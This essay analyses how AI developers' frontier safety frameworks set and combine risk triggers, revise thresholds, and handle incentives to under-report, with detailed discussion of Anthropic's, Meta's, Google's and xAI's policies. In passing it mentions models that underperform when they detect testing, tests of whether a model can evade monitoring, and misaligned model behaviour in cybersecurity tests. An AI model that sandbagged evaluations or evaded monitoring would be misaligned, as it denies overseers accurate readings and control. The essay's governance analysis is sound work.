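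Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum explains that AI developers lack such a history and may face new kinds of failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found none that defined acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of such harm it would tolerate. Outsiders can't check whether a threshold is too high if they don't know how much risk it is meant to allow.

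People can also agree on p and still disagree about L, because a company pays the whole cost of its safeguards but would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. If it bore a tenth of the loss, its L would be 2 instead of 20, and it would act only if p were above 50 percent.

L also depends on what other developers do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That is correct for a single release, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10 percent, and a safeguard is required when the risk is 25 percent above the baseline. If the baseline is always the previous model, the trigger never fires, although after ten models the risk is 2.6 times what it was. If the baseline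 is the risk in a fixed starting year, the trigger fires at the third model. According to the Forum, however, a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline is still better for catastrophic risks, and the developer can take its rivals into account when it chooses the response.

### Combining several indicators

A developer with more than one indicator has to decide how many must fire to trigger the commitment. This example uses three indicators, each of which catches 70 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases. The first two columns of figures assume that the indicators' errors are independent. The last two assume a correlation of 0.5, which would arise, for example, if the three always agreed in half of all cases and were independent in the rest.

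| Act when | Dangers caught | False alarms | Caught, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 97% | 27% | 84% | 19% |
| Two of three fire | 78% | 3% | 74% | 6% |
| All three fire | 34% | 0.1% | 52% | 5% |

If the indicators' errors are independent, requiring two of three to cross their thresholds produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangers than relying on any single indicator. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of dangers.

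The developer can use the decision rule to choose a combination. If the chance of danger is 5 percent before checking the indicators, it becomes 3.9 percent when only one of the three fires, 46 percent when two fire, and 95 percent when all three do. A single alarm slightly lowers the probability because the two silent indicators are evidence of safety. With a threshold of 5 percent, the developer should act on two alarms. If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1 percent and one alarm is enough.

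Agreement among indicators is less informative when they are correlated. When all three indicators raise an alarm, the chance of danger is 95 percent if they are independent, but only 35 percent in the correlated example. If the indicators always agreed, all three rules would perform like a single indicator.

Capability tests are likely to have correlated errors. A model that underperforms when it detects signs of testing could fail several tests at once, and testers who give a model poor tools will underestimate it in every area. Adding a fourth question set does little to fix this. It helps more to add indicators that can go wrong for different reasons, such as an expert panel and monitoring of actual use.

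The combination also determines how soon the trigger can fire, because a rule that requires every indicator can't fire until the slowest one is complete. If a question set takes a week, a red-teaming exercise six weeks and a laboratory trial eight months, "any one" can fire after a week, "two of three" after six weeks and "all three" after eight months.

### How companies combine their tests

Meta used to have an "all" rule. Under its February 2025 framework (Meta, 2025), the first tests checked whether a model had all the "enabling capabilities" for a given threat. For one type of biological or chemical attack by people with little skill, these were graduate-level science, doctoral-level skill in the relevant specialty, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. Only a model with all three was then tested for whether it could "uniquely enable" the attack.

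The logic is sound if every capability is necessary and only the model can supply it. But an attacker might get a missing capability from a textbook, a colleague or another AI system. Errors in the tests also accumulate. If each test independently detects its capability 90 percent of the time, all three tests will detect the capabilities of a model that has them only 73 percent of the time.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the old policy in April 2026, reverses this for cyber attacks. Testers first give the model ten attempts at each of several simple hacking challenges. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, it must take harder tests, and until those are finished Meta rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it as planned. The first test is quite sensitive, since a model that solved each challenge in 13 percent of single attempts would reach 75 percent over ten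 independent attempts.

Screening with the "any one" rule and then confirming with a second test can work better than a single stage. If the second test is independent and catches 90 percent of dangers with a 10 percent false alarm rate, the two stages together catch 88 percent of dangers with a 2.7 percent false alarm rate. The "two of three" rule catches only 78 percent with about as many false alarms. The second stage takes time, but a provisional rating protects the public during the delay.

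Meta has a similar two-stage rule for loss of control over AI systems, in which a model that passes any one of several checkpoints gets harder tests. One checkpoint is consistent success at software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about 12 hours. Most leading models therefore probably pass this checkpoint by now, so the rule depends almost entirely on the second stage.

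The new framework also lowers the general standard for a high rating. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a threat, as a material factor, whereas the old standard for the top level required it to be essential. Meta also changed the label of its top level from "stop" to the weaker-sounding "develop with mitigations", but the response itself changed less than the label. The old rule allowed development to resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards, while the new one requires them to be in place and validated.

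Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines "any" and "all" rules in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can meet the threshold either through the doubling of progress described earlier or by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The first route has two conditions, because the doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. An "all" rule misses fewer real cases when one of its conditions is this easy to satisfy. If Anthropic had to prove that automation caused the doubling, it could argue about the cause for months while the acceleration continued.

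Google's framework sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, and the decision rule shows why two levels can be better than one. If extra tests and early work on safeguards cost 0.1 and avoid a loss of 10, they are worthwhile once p exceeds 1 percent. If the full safeguard costs another 1 and avoids a further loss of 10, it is worthwhile above 10 percent. A single trigger would start the tests and early work too late or the full safeguard too early.

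Google can raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. It may also adjust the threshold if rapid progress is using up the safety buffer. Both powers are reasonable, because an alert that every model sets off is useless. But a company that can change a threshold after its model has reached it should publish the old threshold, the new one and its evidence for the change.

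### Danger shown or danger ruled out

The two trigger wordings compared earlier, "act once danger is shown" and "act unless danger is ruled out", imply very different values of C/L. If "shown" means a probability of 95 percent, waiting for it makes sense only when acting costs almost as much as the loss it avoids. If "ruled out" means a probability below 1 percent, acting unless danger is ruled out makes sense when the avoidable loss is at least 100 times the cost of acting. For catastrophic misuse, the second ratio is much more plausible, which supports the burden of proof that Anthropic applied when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

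Companies don't always apply the same burden of proof throughout. Meta uses its first round of tests to validate the absence of risk, but then rates a model "high" for network attacks only if it completes at least one realistic attack from start to finish without setting off an alarm. When Meta tests whether a model can evade monitoring, however, it is enough that testers cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence. The difference is defensible because a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide the evidence that it can.

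Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe. Anthropic adds that the argument about sabotage can be quite simple if it is required when the risk is merely plausible, because the developer can mostly point to what the model cannot do. These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

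A commitment to rule out danger also needs to specify the highest success rate it would accept. If a model fails all of 59 independent attempts at a task, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 attempts, all of them failures. A developer that hasn't specified a rate could stop after ten failed attempts, when the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level.

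### Testing a trigger on past events

Before adopting a trigger, its designers can work out when it would have fired in the past. They should first list the events that should have set it off and the quiet periods when it should not have fired. Otherwise they may be tempted to count a false alarm as an early warning of something that happened two years later.

Next, designers need the figures that people had at the time. For unemployment, this means the first published rate, dated to when it was published, not the revised rate in today's database. METR's January 2026 estimates used an enlarged set of tasks, so testing a trigger on those estimates for 2023 models uses readings that nobody could have had in 2023. Designers should use the old scores, even if they were worse, or admit that the trigger could not have operated then.

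The people who set the trigger level then run the rule unchanged on past events and record how much warning it gave. A trigger that fires two months before the harm should count as a miss if the safeguard takes three months to build.

A good record may prove little when there are few past events. A rule that caught eight dangers out of eight could still have a true success rate as low as 69 percent, and for three out of three the figure is 37 percent. A good record is even weaker evidence when many rules were tried. A rule that decides by coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of catching five events out of five, but among 20 such rules there is a 47 percent chance that at least one has a perfect record. Designers should therefore choose the trigger level using some of the events and test it on the others.

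No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe, so nobody can measure how many a trigger would have caught. Designers can still count false alarms, check whether a trigger would have fired before smaller incidents, and find out what happened to old thresholds when models reached them. Stelling and colleagues report an example of the last from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Comparing the two versions does not show why xAI removed the thresholds, and outsiders could make the comparison only because the draft was public.

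### What a trigger written in 2020 would have required

The argument for "retroactive if-then commitments" takes this kind of test further. Under it, companies should now act as if they had signed the commitments that safety-minded people would have written in 2020. One imagined trigger is an AI system that seems to deceive people or to fake having the values its developers intended. Models have since done or nearly done such things, so on this argument companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and those safeguards are in place. The pause would apply even if no model had strictly met the condition, because a model that looks potentially dangerous would be reason enough to act.

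The argument is right that people can be tempted to explain away each signal as it arrives, and those with a product to sell have a motive to do so. Someone writing in 2020 had no stake in a model released in 2026.

But people also change their minds about a signal for good reasons. In 2023, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* treated success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a sign that AI could beat humans at mathematics in general. A commenter on the post objected that proving a major theorem requires quite different abilities. OpenAI announced a gold-medal result in July 2025. The mathematician Daniel Litt called such a result immensely impressive but said it did not mean mathematics was solved. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years.

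A difference like this is a good reason to reconsider what a signal means, but it does not show how long AI will take to close the gap. Litt allowed that some or all of the remaining obstacles might be solved soon, or might already have been. People can therefore be too relaxed after reinterpreting a signal, just as they can be too alarmed at first, as happened with the prediction about radiologists described earlier.

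The retroactive argument has two further weaknesses. First, somebody who writes a "2020" trigger today already knows which milestones AI has reached and can choose those. Documents that people wrote at the time, such as xAI's draft, make a fairer test. Second, the imagined commitment combines a very sensitive trigger with a very disruptive response, an open-ended pause. Under the decision rule, apparent deception is enough to justify less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring and a published investigation. It would justify a long pause only if the loss avoided were enormous or other evidence supported the same conclusion.

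A good compromise is to let people reinterpret an old trigger, provided they explain why it no longer means what it used to and commit in advance to the next result that would change their mind. After the Olympiad, that result might have been an AI proof of a well-known open problem.

Written reasons matter because companies revise their policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company has always been able to revise its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Meta now keeps such a log and promises to justify each change. The log's first substantial entry describes the changes in some detail but gives almost no reasons for them.

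### When a response may end

If a response starts and stops at the same level, random error will keep switching it on and off. Suppose the trigger is 50, the true value stays at 50, and monthly readings have a typical error of 2 points. Half the readings will fall on each side of the trigger, and the response will switch on or off five or six times a year. If the response starts at 50 but ends only when a reading falls to 44, random error will produce a reading that low about once in 740 months. The drawback is that the response will last longer than necessary when the danger does recede, by about six months if the true value falls a point a month.

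The decision rule also implies that the threshold for ending the response should be lower than the threshold for starting it. Much of a safeguard's cost comes from building it, and ending the response does not recover that money. If the total cost is 1, with 0.6 spent on building the safeguard and 0.4 on running it, and L is 20, then the safeguard is worth starting above 5 percent and worth keeping above 2 percent.

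The response can also change the indicator. If a filter blocks most attacks, the number of incidents will fall, but that is no reason to remove the filter. Extended unemployment benefits ended early in many states partly because the people receiving them no longer counted in the unemployment rate that determined whether the benefits continued. The indicator used to decide when to end a response should measure the danger without that response, for example by testing the model with its safeguards switched off.

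A model's abilities don't fade the way unemployment does, so an exit rule for capability thresholds can't rely on the score falling. A developer might end a restriction because a better test shows that the alarm was false, because the world has become better defended, or because it has deleted the model. Anthropic in effect has no exit for its safeguards against known types of chemical and biological weapons, since it promises to keep them at least as robust over time. This suits a lasting danger, provided the company can replace a measure with a better one.

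Meta sets a lower risk threshold for resuming work on a model than for stopping it. Before work on a "critical" model can continue, safeguards must bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", not just to "high". Meta also gives a numerical example, which is rare. On a test of requests related to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of attack.

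The second figure is low. If a model withstood 40 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would get an unsafe answer 94 percent of the time. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models and will consider other evidence. But in its cyber tests, Meta gives the model ten attempts when deciding whether it is dangerous, and it should give an attacker at least as many when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

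## Who measures, who declares, and how consequences affect the measurement

A decision rule works only if the people applying it want the right answer. Under most frontier safety frameworks, the same company tests its model, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and bears the consequences. The company has a strong reason to hope for a low result if a high one could keep its best model off the market.

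### How a costly response distorts the reading

A reading can be biased without anyone lying. Suppose a model is above a threshold, and each test has an 80 percent chance of showing it. The staff accept any low result, but they repeat the test after a high one and declare the threshold crossed only after three high results in a row. They will declare it only 51 percent of the time. Repeating a test is good practice when a mistake would have serious consequences, but repeating only the high results creates a bias.

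Choosing among methods has a similar effect. Suppose the staff can analyse the results in five reasonable ways, each typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they choose the lowest figure. If the errors are independent, that figure will typically be nearly 40 percent too low. For an ability that doubles every four months, the declaration will come almost three months late.

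Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described this kind of pressure when the new version came out in February 2026. Under the old version, staff generally understood that the next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research would require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it amounted to the same thing.

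Declaring a threshold crossed could have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought it would have done the public little good while rivals carried on. He felt great pressure within the company to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on schedule, but he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

The admission of pressure is believable, although Karnofsky was also arguing for a change that would relieve it. The assurance about the calls is less reliable, because people under pressure are badly placed to notice a bias spread across many small, defensible choices, and outsiders have seen too little of the evidence to check the calls themselves.

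In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be right. The old policy's pressure to avoid a pause cannot fully explain the weak argument, because the report came out alongside the new policy, under which a different conclusion would no longer have implied a pause.

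Anthropic had been more willing to act on doubt in May 2025, when most of the work on its ASL-3 safeguards was already done. Karnofsky describes the jailbreak protections as an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable, unlike the requirements at the next level. Two decisions at one company are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a developer is more willing to act on doubt when the required response is practical.

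A company can also have an incentive to declare that it has met a threshold. Anthropic announced in a share filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Investors can read such a statement as a warning of risk, but also as a sign that the company's research is advancing quickly. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the declaration to give that impression, but anyone judging a declaration should consider what the company could gain from it as well as what it could lose.

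### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language on 24 February 2026 and replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports.

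Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ widely at the threshold for automated AI research. It recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use the developer's models, or stolen copies of them, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

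Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks. It will report on its progress. These measures are useful, but Anthropic can carry them out without having to show that its models are safe enough to continue.

The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and hopes this will push staff to meet them. Karnofsky argues that the old policy worked much the same way. In his view, people built the jailbreak protections less because of the threat of a pause than because the company had publicly said it would build them and missing the goal would have been embarrassing.

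There is some early evidence for this. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, with only "moderate confidence" of doing so by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bug bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was part of the plan for the automated research threshold, so that part was ready five weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

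Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In mid-November, Zinner found no entry on the company's policy page later than the August Risk Report, so this appears to be the version still in force. It keeps the three-part structure and two narrow promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
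- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

Both promises depend on knowledge of rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. The first is especially unlikely to apply now. A week after Anthropic's declaration in November, OpenAI gave one of its models a High rating in AI self-improvement. The two companies' thresholds differ, but Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close.

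### Escape clauses

The old promise to pause had an exception from the start. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version greatly broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

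Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Under Version 3, it promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An escape clause has its own trigger, usually something a rival has done, and the company that wants to use the clause generally decides whether the trigger has been met. This gives the company a reason to judge its own models less capable, and its rivals more reckless, than they are. Requiring the company to announce that it is using the clause helps, because the announcement is embarrassing. Karnofsky doubted this, expecting that in the present political climate nobody would be alarmed and other developers would learn that they could drop their promises too.

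It would be better for somebody else to confirm what the rival has done. Version 3.4 takes a small step in this direction. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Both bodies are still part of Anthropic's governance, but they do not run the company day to day.

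### Dates in place of events

The old policy required its main response when a model crossed a threshold, whereas a Risk Report is due three to six months after the last one, whether or not anything has happened. A calendar deadline is much harder to put off because everyone can see whether the report has appeared.

It also limits how long a danger can go unreported. A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after that. A change just after the cut-off date could go unreported for seven months, and the average wait would be four months. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in seven months.

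To shorten the wait, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. (It also promises one for significantly more capable public releases.) This brings back the event trigger, because the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination. However, the determination now leads to a document and some bad publicity instead of a pause, so the company has less reason to delay it.

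Reporting on a fixed schedule gives up the safeguard, because a report informs readers but doesn't require anyone to act. Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Each report can accurately show only a small increase in risk since the last one, which is the moving baseline problem described earlier.

The August report shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of this approach. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months during contractors' conversations with its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap covered 133 million exchanges. The new policy made it harder to keep such a lapse quiet, because each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

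But the disclosure came late. If the gap opened after Anthropic switched on its safeguards in May 2025, it must have been open in February 2026, when the first Risk Report came out. A reporting deadline cannot make a company notice a problem sooner. Noticing sooner requires someone to test continually whether the safeguards are running.

Anthropic also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once an unwelcome conclusion no longer had drastic consequences. The change supports that prediction only weakly, because the incidents were already public and would have made an unchanged assessment hard to defend.

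### How Anthropic came to declare a threshold in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful test of the new arrangements, because crossing it no longer requires the company to stop. The declaration still took some time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the threshold | −7 |
| 15 July | METR later finds it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by now | 0 |
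| August | Anthropic reports acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | About 30 |
| 26 October | A share filing warns that Anthropic may notice acceleration only afterwards | 103 |
| 2 November | A new version adds that this has already happened | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold | 118 |

The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the August report. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but METR thought that version understated how much progress had sped up. No existing method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a decision this close to the threshold depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

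There is no good evidence that Anthropic hid a crossing in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models at the time was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The delay probably had more to do with how hard acceleration is to measure than with reluctance to declare it.

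In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors kept the overall pace constant. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not show. That reason is sensible, and Anthropic published it. But Anthropic made the change a week before its models may have crossed the threshold, so it will have trouble convincing outsiders that the two are unrelated.

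The November declaration is harder to check than the August figures because it rests on what Anthropic expects from future models. Anthropic would not let METR publish some of the evidence, including forecasts about those models, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, since a safety review should not accelerate the race, but withholding the forecasts leaves the public without the main evidence for the declaration.

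Outsiders could easily have missed the declaration. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published a system card saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the card covered one model, while the filing covered the company's expected progress.

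The difference could matter for outside review. Version 3.4 requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and the public version of the report omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a model that has crossed it, in which case the declaration would not by itself make a review compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, which is a better protection because it doesn't depend on how the company's managers interpret the threshold.

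Anthropic has sought reviews voluntarily, and the terms have improved. For an October review of a different section of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not check the underlying data.

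For the November reviews, METR saw extensive private data and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything important. The right to say this is valuable even when the evidence stays secret, because it lets readers tell a complete review from an incomplete one.

### The critics and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is one of the harshest critics of the change but did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka's complaint is about the promise that the policy bound the company. Employees made that promise on more than a dozen occasions, Habryka says, and it helped them answer critics and made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

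Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely conceded the point, writing that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism. But Thomas pointed out that no version had clearly defined a "commitment" or what would follow from breaking one. Karnofsky's defence is that the policy always allowed for revision, that its purpose was to prepare the way for regulation, and that changing it took about a year of work.

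Habryka's argument is stronger. A company can promise to pause and still keep the right to revise its policy, if it uses that right to correct mistakes. If it can also use that right to remove the pause once a pause becomes likely, outsiders cannot rely on the promise in the one situation it was made for. Karnofsky's account of the intentions behind the policy may well be accurate, but outsiders could judge the policy only by its text and by what employees told them.

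Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the promise than to break it quietly later. But Mowshowitz objected to calling the new goals commitments, since a company that has just withdrawn one set of promises can withdraw another. In a second post, Mowshowitz described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. On this view, readers should treat the policy as a statement of what Anthropic intends to do, and decide how far they trust the people in charge.

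Mowshowitz also feared that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour to justify almost any risk, and offered to admit the mistake publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. In early December the pause was less than a week old, and it applied to releases, not to all development, so it does not yet show whether he was mistaken. It does show that a company can pause without having promised to. But nobody could have predicted this pause from the policy, and other developers and governments cannot plan around a decision that the company has not committed to in advance.

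Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive as they studied it. They like that Risk Reports cover internal models and explain why Anthropic chose to go ahead. They also think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. However, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

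Karnofsky's reply to the second worry is that no leading developer would have slowed down much because of such a policy anyway, so there is little to lose. Events since then have made this less convincing. OpenAI's training delays in August were short, and the Hugging Face break-in caused part of them, but the company's own framework did require stronger safeguards for Astra. A threshold that triggers demanding requirements can still change what a company does, at least if the company can meet them within weeks.

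Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Karnofsky answers that outside review is new and risky for the company, because a careless reviewer could do a lot of damage with claims that Anthropic could not rebut without revealing secrets. METR's reviews since then have partly met the objection by showing that a company can give outsiders considerable access and that the outsiders will sometimes disagree with it in public.

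### Grading the written frameworks

Outsiders can also judge companies by the text of their policies. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers could have scored 52 percent.

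That figure implies that every company could have improved by copying others, so a lack of known methods did not hold them back. But they would still have missed nearly half of the marks, because some good practices, such as the explicit limit on risk discussed earlier, were missing from every framework.

A grade for a written framework is weak evidence of whether the company follows it. A developer could score well by promising a pause it would not carry out. Karnofsky would rather see companies compete on the quality of their risk reports, which readers can compare. That makes sense for judging a company's current safety work, but the text of the framework still matters. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but not for failing to act on an intention it never wrote down.

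### Proposals from late 2026

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government part of this decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

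The table compares this outline with OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, described earlier, and with two existing arrangements.

| | What starts the process | Who measures | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A date, or Anthropic's own finding | Anthropic, with some outside review | A report and planned safety work |
| EU code and the law behind it | The developer finds that its case for safety no longer holds | The developer, though the Commission can inspect | A new risk assessment; the Commission can order a recall |
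| Amodei's outline | Among other things, a much stronger model that could help build the next | Developers, outside testers and evaluators inside companies | A wait of 60 to 90 days; government can block training |
| OpenAI's proposal | Perplexity and other tests reach a shared threshold | Each developer could calculate perplexity during training | The developer must show adequate safeguards before going further |

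Unlike most capability thresholds, Amodei's waiting period can begin without anyone finding that a model is dangerous. The model only has to be much stronger than the last one, which is easier to show. Companies could still argue about what "much stronger" means, so a law would need to name the tests and the size of the gap in advance.

The wait may also be too short for outsiders to finish their work. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it covered, more than three weeks after a 90-day wait would have ended. Evaluators who already work inside the company could be faster, since they would not have to negotiate access or learn its systems each time. Without them, the wait would mostly give the developer more time to examine its own model.

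Giving the government power to block training would separate the decision from the company's revenue, but officials could still have motives to misread the evidence. If they block a harmless model, its developer will complain immediately, and a government that wants to stay ahead of other countries may be reluctant to stop its leading companies. Publishing the evaluators' findings before officials decide would at least let the public see when officials overrule them.

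Perplexity leaves less room for judgement than an expert panel does, because a computer calculates it from a given text, but choosing the text still takes judgement. A developer that knew the text could train on it or avoid material like it, depending on which score it wanted. An outside body should therefore keep the text secret and run the calculation itself. OpenAI's "other tests" would need the same protection.

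### Questions to ask of any commitment

1. Who measures, and what do they lose if the reading is high? If it is the developer, someone else should be able to repeat the test. Ask whether staff check low readings as carefully as high ones, and whether they chose the method of analysis before they saw the results.

2. Could the company actually carry out the response? If a threshold demands security that nobody knows how to build, the company will be under great pressure not to declare it. An early threshold with an affordable response is more likely to fire on time. It can then lead to stricter steps as the evidence grows.

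3. Who sees the data? A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find errors in its reasoning but may miss evidence that it left out. If some evidence must stay secret, the reviewer should be free to say so and to say whether it affects the conclusion.

4. Who can revise the trigger, and how quickly? At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period of, say, 90 days would let outsiders object first. During that time, the old threshold should continue to apply to any model that the company has already begun to test.

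5. Who decides that an exception applies? If a rival's behaviour can release the company from its promise, someone other than the company should confirm what the rival has done.

6. What happens if no one declares that the condition holds? Under most frameworks, nothing does. Extended unemployment benefits begin when a published number meets a formula, so no official has to make a declaration. Few AI risks can be reduced to one number, but a commitment can set a default instead: the safeguard takes effect on a fixed date unless an outside reviewer has confirmed in writing that the model does not need it. Delay then costs the developer something, and it has a reason to get the measurement done.
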